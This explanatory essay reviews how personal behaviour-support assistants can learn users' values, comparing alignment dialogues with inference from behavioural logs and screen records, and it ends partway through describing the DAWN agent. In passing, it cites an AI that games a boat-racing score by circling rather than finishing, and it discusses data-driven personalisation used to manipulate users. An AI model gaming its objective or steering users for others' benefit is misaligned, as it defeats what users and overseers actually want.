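# How personal AI assistants learn what their users value: conversation compared with behavioural data

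## The behaviour-support assistant and the argument for asking

A behaviour-support assistant is software that helps people act the way they want to act. Some remind people to take their medicine; others plan workouts, suggest meals or coach people through quitting smoking. They reach users through text messages, websites, phone apps or animated characters, and many use techniques from research on behaviour change, such as setting goals, planning actions and tracking progress. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines general-purpose assistants as agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Unlike a general-purpose assistant, which can complete a task such as booking a swimming lane for the user, a behaviour-support assistant succeeds only if the user goes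 swimming.

Software with that aim needs some idea of what its user wants to become. It can get this from records of what the user does or from what the user says. Pei-Yu Chen and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente argue that it should mainly ask the user.

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) opens its argument with a fictional user named John, who describes his ideal exercise schedule to his assistant and asks for reminders. He later stops liking the schedule, but the reminders keep coming. When he complains, the assistant asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise. John says he hasn't but wants more variety, and he asks for swimming and less predictable suggestions. Without this short exchange, the assistant would have had only a run of ignored reminders, which could equally mean that John had given up on exercise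 or that he was bored with his routine.

### What the assistant has to represent

A value is something, such as health, family or comfort, that a person considers important in life and uses to judge actions. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, notes that adults' values are relatively stable and that psychologists have drawn up several inventories of them. The best known, by Shalom Schwartz, now arranges 19 values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides.

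A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options. John now prefers swimming to his old routine, though health is as important to him as before. A preference can also conflict with a value. On a wet evening John may prefer the sofa to either workout, even if he cares more about his health than about an evening's comfort.

Goals sit between the two. John's goal might be to exercise three times a week. Chen distinguishes this behaviour goal from the purpose behind it, since people go to the gym for different reasons, such as losing weight, building muscle or seeing friends. Desired behaviour is what John thinks he wants to be doing, as opposed to what he does now. Skipping a workout he had planned is non-adherence, but the skipped workout alone doesn't show whether he lapsed or changed his mind.

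The assistant stores information about John in a user model, a representation of his goals, values, preferences, habits and circumstances. John can fill in parts of it himself, for instance through a questionnaire, or the software can infer them from his use of the app. Chen and her colleagues have in mind a semantic user model, which explicitly records how activities, contexts, goals and values are related. It might record that swimming is a form of exercise, that exercise promotes health and that running in the rain reduces comfort. If the model also includes how much John cares about health and comfort, the assistant can use these relations to choose a suggestion.

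Misalignment, in their usage, means that the support does not match what the user needs or wants. John's user model was correct on the first day and went out of date, but a user model can also be wrong from the start without anyone noticing. *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes a second episode, in which the assistant suggests that John cycle to work for his health. John does cycle to work, but out of concern for the environment. The suggestion fits his behaviour, but the stored reason is wrong. The error would matter if, for example, the assistant later proposed replacing the ride with a drive to the gym.

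### Five things an assistant could align with

If support should match what John needs or wants, we still have to decide which of his wants count. The philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted the possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), mostly with a single person and a single AI system in mind, and Chen and her colleagues adopt five of them. Suppose John wants to be fit next year, but at six o'clock tonight he is tired, wants to rest, and tells the assistant to leave him alone.

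| Target | The assistant does | With John tonight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | what he tells it to do | It goes silent, and on a literal reading it stays silent for good |
| Intentions | what he means it to do | It drops tonight's session and returns tomorrow |
| Revealed preferences | what his behaviour shows he prefers | It has logged many skipped evenings, so it stops planning evening workouts |
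| Interests | what is objectively best for him | It weighs his fatigue against his health and may urge him to go, whatever he has said |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as he or society defines that | It follows a principle, for example that John may decide this for himself unless he lets someone else down |

Gabriel finds a problem with each target on its own. An assistant that follows instructions may take them too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. John's request for more random suggestions could also be taken too literally, since a workout prompt at three in the morning would satisfy it. An assistant that follows intentions avoids this problem, but it needs a good grasp of unspoken context, and a person's intentions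 can be irrational or misinformed.

Revealed preferences are useful because the evidence is available and the assistant can respond to it in real time. But Gabriel points out that many aims could explain the same behaviour. He adds that people harm themselves through ignorance, addiction or severe discounting of the future, and that people with few opportunities may learn to want less. Several causes could explain John's skipped evenings, and only some would be reasons to help him skip more.

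An assistant aligned with its user's interests follows a standard from outside the user. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of a good life (health, security, relationships, autonomy), so such an assistant would not help its user to self-harm. But a person is not necessarily entitled to something just because it is in their interest. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the targets and leave the user room to direct the system within set limits.

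Gabriel's list has six entries, but Chen and her colleagues leave out informed preferences, meaning what John would want if he were rational and had all the relevant information. This is close to desired behaviour, but the two differ in who corrects John's wants. An assistant that follows informed preferences has to start from what John actually wants and work out what he would choose if he were better informed, whereas desired behaviour is what John himself says he is aiming at, after whatever reflection he has given it.

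The word "values" also means different things in the two works. Gabriel uses it for what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, which is a moral matter and often one for a whole society. Chen and colleagues mean personal values, the things John himself finds important, and set aside what would be morally right for him to do. They also don't choose between his wish to rest tonight and his wish to be fit next year. They count support that fits neither wish as misalignment, and where the two conflict, they want John and the assistant to look at the situation together and decide how to balance them.

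### Records and conversation

Behavioural data are records of what a user did, such as steps, purchases, logged meals, clicks, and reminders opened or dismissed. An assistant can use them to estimate when John usually exercises, which prompts he responds to and what he tends to do at weekends. Some weight-loss programmes already use reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error, to suggest activities based on the user's recent physical activity. A more ambitious method, reward inference, works backwards from a person's choices to what they seem to be trying to achieve. Once recording has started, John does not have to answer any questions, and the data accumulate for as long as he carries his phone.

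In conversation, the assistant collects self-reports, which are users' statements about their own values, goals or reasons. The thesis gives the example of Sarah, a professional with a demanding job, who dismisses a suggestion to go for a run. When asked why, she says she was too stressed after work and preferred something lighter. The assistant adds this to its user model and adjusts later suggestions. Questionnaires also collect self-reports, but Chen notes that people who have to name their values directly may give incomplete or hypothetical answers that do not match how they act in real situations. She hopes that questions about a particular occasion, such as this afternoon's run, will get better answers. Her project began before large language models were widely used, and she treats them as a possible engine for such conversations, though designers must still decide what the assistant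 should ask and when.

### The argument in five premises

*AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2022) first presented the proposal as a one-page paper at a conference on AI, ethics and society. The full version, with four co-authors, followed in January 2023. It starts from the problem of AI alignment, which is how to get AI systems to do what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed that such systems should learn human values by observing human behaviour. Patrick Butlin had then named two complications: people's values differ, and people are sometimes irrational, so their behaviour is an uncertain guide to their values. Chen and her co-authors set the first complication aside by considering only one user and one assistant. The second remains, and it arises constantly in behaviour support, because people turn to such software when they are not doing what they want to do.

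They argue from five premises for an alignment dialogue, a conversation in which the user and the assistant try to reach or restore a match between the assistant's support and the user's needs.

1. Behavioural data record past behaviour, and the user wants help with behaviour that has not happened yet. John's log contains the sessions he completed and the sessions he skipped. If he has never swum since installing the app, swimming is not in the log at all, although it is what he now wants to do. John can describe a future that his records do not contain.

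2. Values and goals are hard to infer from data. Here the authors rely on work from 2018 by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on inferring the preferences of agents who do not act rationally. Sarah's case shows the practical side of the difficulty: her dismissed prompt looks the same whether rain, a meeting or exhaustion kept her indoors. In a conversation she can state the reason, and the value behind it, in so many words.

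3. Data-driven models are opaque to the user. The relation between the data that go in and the advice that comes out is complex, so users find it difficult to understand how the system works or to adapt it to their preferences. Goals and reasons are concepts that people already use about themselves. An assistant that stores its user model in those terms can also explain itself in them, for example by telling John that it suggested the pool because he had asked for variety.

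4. Data-driven personalisation lends itself to manipulation. The authors take this from Marijn Sax, who wrote in 2021 about health apps run for profit. The techniques that fit a prompt to John's habits can also steer him towards whatever serves the company behind the app. On Sax's account, manipulation works partly by getting inside a person's decision-making instead of engaging with the person openly. A direct conversation does engage openly, and so, the authors suggest, it may reduce the risk.

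5. Conversation lets the user report changes that the assistant cannot see. John may have a cold, a new job or a new opinion of his schedule. Each of these can make yesterday's good suggestion a bad one, and he can mention any of them in a sentence.

Chen and colleagues conclude that direct conversation should be "the primary and ultimate source of information" about a user's preferences and values.

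The argument changes in later versions. The 2023 conference paper repeats the points about past behaviour, inference and opacity but leaves out manipulation. The thesis adds that a human coach understands a client through stories, memory and shared experience, whereas software usually works with structured profiles. Chen argues that users should help write those profiles because behavioural data alone often do not show the reasoning and context behind a person's actions.

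### What asking costs

When the Dutch group showed sample dialogues to 13 people in two focus groups, participants frequently asked why the system could not just learn from their behaviour automatically. Chen and colleagues concede that answering questions takes effort, but they note that tracking may intrude on privacy and that the assistant needs an accurate user model to give correct support. They conjecture a trade-off between privacy, correctness and effort, and consider it "difficult if not impossible" to have an assistant that gives correct support without tracking users or asking them anything.

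John's assistant could read his heart rate, location and calendar and perhaps infer that he is tired, but it would have to monitor him all day. It could ask him every evening how he feels, which would try his patience. Or it could do neither and keep recommending the old schedule.

The paper does not say where the best balance lies. Participants differed in how much effort or tracking they would accept, and the same person's answer might change with the moment, the situation or the way the assistant asks. The paper leaves it to further research to find out whether users see this as a trade-off at all.

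The group has also described the role of conversation in different ways. In the January 2023 paper it is the primary source. In the conference paper of the same year, Chen and colleagues call dialogue "a complementary approach" and grant that an assistant may learn some things, such as a user's current habits, by analysing behavioural data. The two descriptions lead to different designs for John's assistant. If conversation is primary, the assistant can ask about a string of skipped workouts, but it relies on John's answer to judge whether anything is wrong with the support. If conversation is complementary, it can take his habits from the log and ask only about what the log leaves out.

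## Inferring values from a user's choices

The first premise in the argument for asking is that a log holds what John has done, while he wants help with something he does not do yet. Chen and colleagues are right about what the log holds, but reward inference is meant to extract more from it than a list of past actions. Software that copied John's habits could only plan more of the same. If it can infer his goal, it can look for better ways to achieve it, including ways he has never tried. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this as a usual reason for inferring people's goals instead of imitating their behaviour, because goals carry over to new settings and a system needs them if it has to do better than the person it observes.

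An assistant could use John's past choices to predict how much he would want to swim, even though he has never swum. Suppose that how much he wants an activity depends on a few of its features, such as how healthy, tiring and monotonous it is. If his past choices show how much weight he gives each feature, the assistant can apply the same weights to swimming. But the features must vary across those choices. If the log contains only one running route and the sofa, every run is equally healthy, tiring and monotonous, so the assistant can't tell whether John's reluctance comes from the fatigue or the monotony. Past choices can therefore help predict future ones, but whether they show what people value is a harder question.

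### From choices to utilities

Reward inference starts from a record of the options a person had and the ones they took. The analyst assumes a model of how choices follow from utility, a number representing how much the person wants an outcome. A program then looks for the utilities that would make the recorded choices most likely. Many methods instead give each candidate set of utilities a probability, which combines how plausible it was before the choices were observed with how well it predicts them.

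The usual model allows for some mistakes:

P(a) ∝ exp(b · U(a))

In the formula P(a) ∝ exp(b · U(a)), P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and U(a) is the utility of that action. The number b describes how closely choices follow utility. When b = 0, every option is equally likely, and when b is large, the person almost always takes the option with the highest utility. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we get actual probabilities by dividing each exp(b · U(a)) by the sum of these terms over all the options. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this one of the most common models in the field. In that paper's version, U(a) includes later consequences as well as immediate ones.

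With only two options the sum cancels, which leaves

ln [P(run) / P(rest)] = b · [U(run) − U(rest)]

The left side is the log-odds of running, which we can estimate by counting. Suppose John could have run on each of 30 evenings and ran on 6. The odds are 6 to 24, so the log-odds are ln(6/24) = −1.39. With b = 1, U(run) − U(rest) = −1.39, so in this model John prefers rest. A different positive b would change the size of the gap (b = 2 gives −0.69) but not its sign. An assistant that took this result at face value would stop suggesting runs.

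### One log, opposite advice

This calculation gives a run a single utility, as if John felt all of its costs and benefits when he chose, but the effort comes tonight and most of the benefit comes later. When someone keeps skipping runs he planned himself, an obvious possible explanation is present bias, which means giving immediate costs and pleasures more weight than one endorses on reflection.

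To put it into the model, let a run cost John 3 tonight and bring a later benefit B, and let rest be worth 0. At six o'clock John counts only a fraction k of the later benefit. The utility that drives his choice is then kB − 3, and the log tells us that

kB − 3 = −1.39, so kB = 1.61.

We can work out only the product of k and B from the data, not either value separately. On reflection, John would count the whole benefit, B, so a run is worth B − 3 to him overall.

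| Share k of the benefit that John counts when choosing | Benefit B | Overall worth of a run, B − 3 | Advice that follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.61 | −1.39 | Drop the runs |
| 0.5 | 3.23 | +0.23 | Running is just worth the effort |
| 0.4 | 4.03 | +1.03 | Help him to run more |

The advice reverses at a k of about 0.54. Every row predicts 6 runs in 30 evenings, so we can't choose between them by checking which predicts John best. A longer log wouldn't help. If John ran on 60 of 300 evenings, the margin of error around −1.39 would shrink from about ±0.9 to about ±0.3, but we would still be estimating only the product kB, not k and B separately.

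Knowing k would not be enough, because the cost of 3 was also an assumption. Suppose another test had shown that k is 0.4. If a run costs John 3, it is worth +1.03 to him overall, as in the table. If it costs him only 1.5, then B is 0.28 and the run is worth −1.22.

Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for environments in which each episode ends after a limited number of steps. In nearly every such environment, even if an analyst knows exactly how a person acts and exactly how that person discounts the future, the person's rewards remain too ambiguous to work out what would be best under a different discounting rule. For John, a behaviour-support assistant needs to use the patient rule he would endorse on reflection. The theorem places no limits on the form of the rewards and applies to one environment at a time, so further assumptions about John could still narrow the answer.

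### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Present bias is only one reason people fail to act on their values. John could also be forgetful, overoptimistic or wrong about the weather. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), whose work supports Chen's second premise, consider all such failings together.

A person's policy π is a complete rule for what they do in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A planner p turns these wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π perfectly, so the result does not depend on a lack of data.

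Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Without assumptions about the planner, John's entire behaviour is therefore compatible with any values. Regret is the gap between what an assistant achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some compatible reward function.

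Preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones, such as a planner that ignores what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, made up of the person's wants and a planner that turns those wants into actions. They measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their second theorem, which they state informally, is that for any sensible account of a person's wants and failings, there are absurd accounts that are simpler, and an account with exactly opposite wants that is about equally simple.

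The proof begins with a lower limit. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so a program for any pair that explains the policy is nearly a program for π already. No explanation can be much shorter than π itself. Three absurd accounts come close to that limit:

- John wants nothing, and his planner simply outputs π.
- John wants to do exactly what he does. Each action he takes has reward 1, every other action has reward 0, and he always picks the highest.
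- John wants the opposite of everything he does. Each action he takes has reward −1, every other action has reward 0, and he always picks the lowest.

Given π, each of these accounts needs only a few more lines of code. The account with opposite wants is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of the reward and a planner that reverses it again. The same reversal works in the noisy-choice formula. With b = −1 and a utility difference of +1.39 in favour of running, it predicts John's 6 evenings exactly as well as before.

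The remaining step is to show that the sensible account is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details. It would also have to specify what counts as irrational, and people disagree about that across cultures, within them and even with their own earlier answers. This information has to come from somewhere other than π. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. They also have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

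Despite this result, it may still be possible to infer values from behaviour. People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, but once a few are in place, data might settle the rest. One such assumption might be that John's considered plans count for more than his choices at six o'clock. A language model that reads personal records needs such assumptions too, though it may pick them up from human writing.

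The theorem also applies only to outward behaviour. An appendix gives the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She might want his money and have concluded that her cards are probably better. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confident play that he holds the better hand. We could tell these explanations apart if we could see the procedure she used to decide and knew what its parts stood for.

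Talking is behaviour too, so a complete policy includes everything John would say in reply to any question. "I want to get fit" is evidence of his values only if we assume that he is sincere and knows his own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of this assumption, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. So the theorem supports Chen's claim that a log is not enough, but it gives conversation no special standing. The case for asking depends on "John usually knows what he wants" being a safer assumption than any we could make about the exact strength of his biases. That seems plausible for a goal such as getting fit, but less so for his reasons for skipping a particular run.

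### Building the bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) states the assumptions used to infer values from choices and examines what follows from them. It gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value.

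People in their model can have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d days away gets the weight 1/(1 + d). Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, such a person compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If the same offers are 30 and 31 days away, the comparison is 3.2 against 3.4, and the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, when the $100 is available immediately, they change their mind and take it. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage for each day of delay, never produces such a reversal.

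People's choices depend heavily on whether they foresee the reversal. Skalse and Abate give an example close to John's situation, in which joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising there −16, and the later benefit +30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercise and its benefit are each a step closer, and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Three people who value exercise equally can therefore act differently. A naive person, who doesn't foresee the reversal, joins but never exercises. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't join. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, joining and exercising.

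Evans and colleagues set their examples in a small grid-shaped town, where the shortest way to a vegetarian café leads past a doughnut shop. One character, Alice, sets out for the café by that route but ends up in the doughnut shop. Another, Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise, for characters who are naive, sophisticated or free of present bias, and computes how probable each combination is given the route. It finds that Alice's choices may be very noisy, or that she may be naive and like the café somewhat more than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them.

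In another example, a character visits the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model without present bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. A model that includes present bias gives a probability of 0.59 that the character prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% said that the character preferred the café.

Evans and colleagues regard this as agreement, but it is weak support. The margin of error was 7 percentage points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. The character was also a figure on a map, so there was no real preference to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

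In the other experiments, people were readier to see the character's choice as a lapse when they already had some idea of what the character wanted. One group of 120 people first saw the character choose the café on earlier trips, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. A second group saw a route with no history and wrote their own explanations. They more often wrote that the character preferred the place or didn't know that a nearer shop was open. An assistant that knows only John's log is in the same position as the second group.

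*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) presents a method for estimating the parameters of a person's discount function from decision data, in a later attempt to extend the approach. Such estimates are useful if present bias explains the person's choices, but they don't establish whether it does.

### When people use something more and like it less

Present bias makes the log understate how much John values effortful activities such as running, and overstate how much he values tempting ones. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies temptation on online platforms and compares the user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. The paper assumes that the platform,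 like the host, wants to please its users, so the problem comes from how it interprets their behaviour and not from greed.

In their model, a user watches a stream of items and has two ways of deciding whether to continue. "System 2" looks ahead and weighs the next item against other uses of the time. "System 1" is impulsive: if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Four numbers describe the situation. Each item is worth v on average while the user still wants more, and time away from the platform is worth W per item. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q, and impulse takes over with probability p, which the authors call moreishness. If the user opens the app at all, the expected benefit S and the expected session length T are

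S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the items the user wants, an average of 1/(1 − q) items. The second covers the p/(1 − p) items the user goes on to watch on impulse, each wasting time worth W. Suppose John watches videos on the evenings when he doesn't run, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Change to the videos | q | p | Videos per session, T | Benefit to John, S |
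| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| They hold his interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| They are harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| They are harder still to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, John watches 4 videos but gets four times as much benefit from them in one case as in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases. If p rises above 0.8, the benefit becomes negative, John stops opening the app, and his sessions drop from 6 videos to none. The platform's numbers would have improved steadily until he quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are among a platform's heaviest users.

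They prove that when the content with the longest sessions is not the content that benefits users most, it must either be more moreish or keep people interested for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is worth about the same, maximising use comes close to maximising benefit. So records of use are not always a bad guide. A count of completed swims is probably a better guide to what John values than the minutes he spends in a fitness app, since few people find it hard to stop swimming.

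All of this is theory, without data from real users. The paper also assumes that the wishes of system 2 are the person's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Most people would accept it for crisps, but it is less obvious for a man who wants to rest after a hard day.

A platform could run a small satisfaction survey to check whether longer sessions go with happier users. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings in a similar way. It gives each item two values for each user: enrichment, which is what the user really gets from it, and temptation, which is its immediate pull. Choices and ratings both depend on the two values, but the paper assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it.

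In a made-up example, enrichment has a weight of 0.3 in John's choices and 0.8 in his ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight. A stretching routine with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.8 when he chooses and 6.8 when he rates. A video of sporting accidents with enrichment 2 and temptation 8 scores 6.2 when he chooses and 3.2 when he rates. John picks the video but rates the routine higher, and this difference shows which is more tempting and which is more enriching. Anwar and colleagues report that, in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, their method beat both recommenders that relied on choices alone and recommenders that suggested whatever was most enriching.

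The second comparison matters for behaviour support because advice helps only if people follow it. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. An assistant with information only about John's values might keep suggesting an hour's run, when his behaviour shows that he would swim for 20 minutes. Algorithms that learn which prompts work address this part of the problem, but someone still has to specify what the prompts should achieve. The method of Anwar and colleagues gets its information about enrichment from ratings, a simple form of self-report.

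### Acts that show what people want to want

The best defence of behavioural data is that people also take steps to resist temptation, and those steps appear in the record. A commitment device is a way for people to restrict their own later choices or make some of them more expensive. If John blocks the video app after six o'clock, or promises a friend €20 for every run he skips, he is acting on a view of how he wants to behave. Beth's detour around the doughnut shop is evidence of the same kind. This weakens the first premise, because a record of past behaviour can include evidence that someone wants to behave differently in future.

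Such acts can even settle the problem with k. Suppose that on Sundays John books his runs for the coming week and pays a small deposit for each. Both the effort and the benefit are still in the future, so he discounts both, and the utility behind his choice is k(B − 3). If he books 18 of the 30 evenings, the log-odds are 0.41, so kB − 3k = 0.41. We know from his actual runs that kB = 1.61, so 3k is about 1.2. That makes k 0.4 and B 4, so a run is worth +1 to him overall and the assistant should help him to run.

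This is a real gain, and John has not had to answer a question. But the inference assumes that a run has the same drawbacks and benefits for him in both situations, that his choices are equally noisy in both, and that present bias explains the gap. Someone could argue that John is least realistic on Sundays, when he enjoys picturing himself as a runner, and that he judges better at six o'clock, when he is tired. The deposit makes this less likely, but the numbers alone are not enough to rule it out.

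Researchers have found similar evidence in ordinary use. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of an online DVD rental service in which customers rented and returned films in an order that differed from their queues. A queue, like John's bookings, is a choice made in advance. They also cite work that treats a user's likelihood of returning as a sign of long-term satisfaction, and work that treats a "show me less of this" button as an especially reliable sign of what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues propose watching how many users add break reminders to their own feeds. If that number rises while the platform is optimising for longer sessions, users probably don't want to spend the extra time. They caution that such conclusions can't come from the data alone, because they depend on the designer's idea of what a feature does.

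We can infer much less from the absence of a commitment. A naive person sees no need for one, and a sophisticated person may have none available. In the gym example, a person who foresees the lapse never joins, so they look the same as someone with no interest in fitness. Commitments are therefore the best evidence about people who know they have a problem and have found a tool to deal with it. This describes some users of a behaviour-support assistant, since installing the assistant can be a way of dealing with a problem. But the installation shows only that John wanted help with something, and he may have changed his mind since.

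Even a clear act can have more than one possible reason. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports on how people give feedback to recommendation systems. Three participants had tried switching off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. When the researchers asked why, the participants' reasons included concern for privacy and a wish to avoid addiction by keeping the platform from learning their tastes too well. Only the second reason makes the act a commitment device, but the platform's records would show the same event in either case.

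Deletions and returns are ambiguous in the same way. John may delete his running app because he has given up, or because he has taken up swimming. If he returns to a stop-smoking programme a week after smoking a cigarette, that suggests he still wants to quit. If he reinstalls the video app a week after deleting it, that may be a lapse. To interpret a return correctly, the assistant already needs to know whether he endorses the activity he is returning to.

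Preferences also change over time, which makes values harder to infer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a formal standard called reflective endorsement, which measures how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This handles the case in which John skips a run because he is tired tonight and regrets it in December. But the assistant can't know tonight what John will prefer in December, and if he has stopped caring about fitness by then, he will approve of every skipped run. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic theory paper, suggests that the right preferences to use depend on why they changed. The earlier preferences seem better if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if circumstances changed, for example through illness or parenthood. John might skip runs after the birth of a child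 for either reason.

Recent designs try to record more than the choice itself. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that most recommenders log a hesitant or unwanted click as a success, and it treats the hesitation as a separate signal. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) aims to infer users' motivations from their unstructured interactions. It criticizes earlier systems for mostly letting designers decide what users should get out of them, even though the right aim varies from user to user.

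*Compass* (2026) adjusts social media feeds to what users want on reflection, and it involves them in working out what that is. When it detects a signal such as a dislike, it suggests a preference that the user can create on the spot and later edit on a central page. It also makes small interventions in the feed when someone's behaviour is gradually pulling the recommendations away from those preferences. In John's case, a similar assistant might detect that he has blocked the video app on three evenings and suggest the preference "no videos on weekdays". He could accept it or change it to "no videos until I've been for a swim".

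## Inferring values from digital records with language models

Chen and colleagues' second premise is that values and goals are hard to infer from data. This premise dates from before language models could interpret a person's messages, screen and chat logs. A program that can read Sarah's calendar and messages might discover why she dismissed the suggestion to go for a run. For example, it might find a meeting that ran until seven, or a text to a friend saying she was worn out.

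That would explain one skipped run, but inferring what Sarah values is harder because many values can fit the same choices. Written records have an advantage over a log of choices because people often mention their reasons in them. Several recent studies have tested how much a language model can learn from such records, mostly by checking its conclusions with the people concerned.

### From screenshots to motives

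The systems differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps. Suppose John lets one of them watch his laptop screen.

1. The program collects records, in this case screenshots.
2. A language model writes down what they show, such as "John looked up the pool's opening hours twice" and "John moved his run to Thursday".
3. The model groups observations that may belong together.
4. It proposes a motive or value that would explain each group, such as "John is bored with running and wants to swim".
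5. It may attach a confidence score to the proposal, and it revises the proposal as new records arrive.

The first two steps are mostly transcription, but the others involve interpretation. The same two observations could also mean that John is putting off all exercise.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that stores its user model as a list of plain-language statements, each with a confidence score. The system accepts any input that its underlying language model can read. While one author was writing the paper, it inferred from screenshots, with a confidence of 0.8, that the author was writing the section on general user models. A user could read such a list and see which entries were wrong, but a score of 0.8 can be taken to mean "right eight times in ten" only if testing has shown that about 80% of statements with that score are true.

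That example describes what someone was doing. *Behavior Latticing* uses the same screen-recording software to try to work out why people do things. It differs mainly in how it groups observations. A general user model looks for earlier observations that resemble the new one, so it can miss a motive shared by two actions that look nothing alike. Latticing gives a language model everything observed in one day and asks it to group items that conflict with each other or form a recurring pattern.

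One observation can belong to several groups, and its meaning can differ between them. For example, a woman who juggles administrative tasks may seem overcommitted if she is also volunteering for extra work in her lab, but may seem to be procrastinating if her most important projects lie unfinished. The model writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group, then repeats the process with the insights from several days. This helps it distinguish recurring motives from those specific to one setting. Each final insight comes with the contexts it applies to and the observations that support it.

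### Do people recognise themselves?

To test the insights, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days. They then rated statements about themselves from both systems on a scale from −3 to +3, giving 174 ratings. A typical statement from the general user model was that a participant used a particular timer website in his work sessions. Latticing produced the insight that the same participant's use of productivity tools reflected an intention to work but didn't always determine what he did.

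Participants found the insights much deeper, meaning that they revealed something important about who the person was. The insights averaged 1.17 for depth, against −0.37 for the general user model, and 1.30 for accuracy, against 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the authors conclude that latticing adds depth without sacrificing accuracy. With nine raters, this is weak evidence that accuracy did not fall, and the averages suggest that it fell slightly.

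The ground truth was also weak, because participants judged each statement after reading it, and it is easy to agree with a well-written description of oneself. One insight the paper counts as accurate, that a participant pursued several commitments without a single clear focus, would fit many students. The researchers could have also shown participants insights about someone else to measure how much of the agreement came from statements that fit almost anyone.

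The errors are relevant to behaviour support. One insight described the time a man spent cooking with friends as being in tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. Another participant said the insights reflected who she was during spring break, when the recording took place, rather than how she saw herself in general.

The instructions to the model may have contributed to such errors. They require at least three insights from each set of observations and suggest looking for tensions and contradictions, so the model has to find something even on an uneventful day. The authors acknowledge that the model tends to overinterpret, and one participant called the insights "dramatized". They suggest adding estimates of uncertainty or letting the model decline to interpret. Without a change like this, John's assistant might treat every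 evening with friends as a threat to his running.

### DAWN, an agent that uses the insights

The researchers also built DAWN, an AI agent that uses the insights to decide how to help. They recorded the screens of 12 more people for at least four days. The system drew its insights from the first three days and looked for tasks in the last one. It found 35 tasks. For each, it selected the two most relevant insights and proposed actions based on them. A baseline agent received facts about the task instead of insights.

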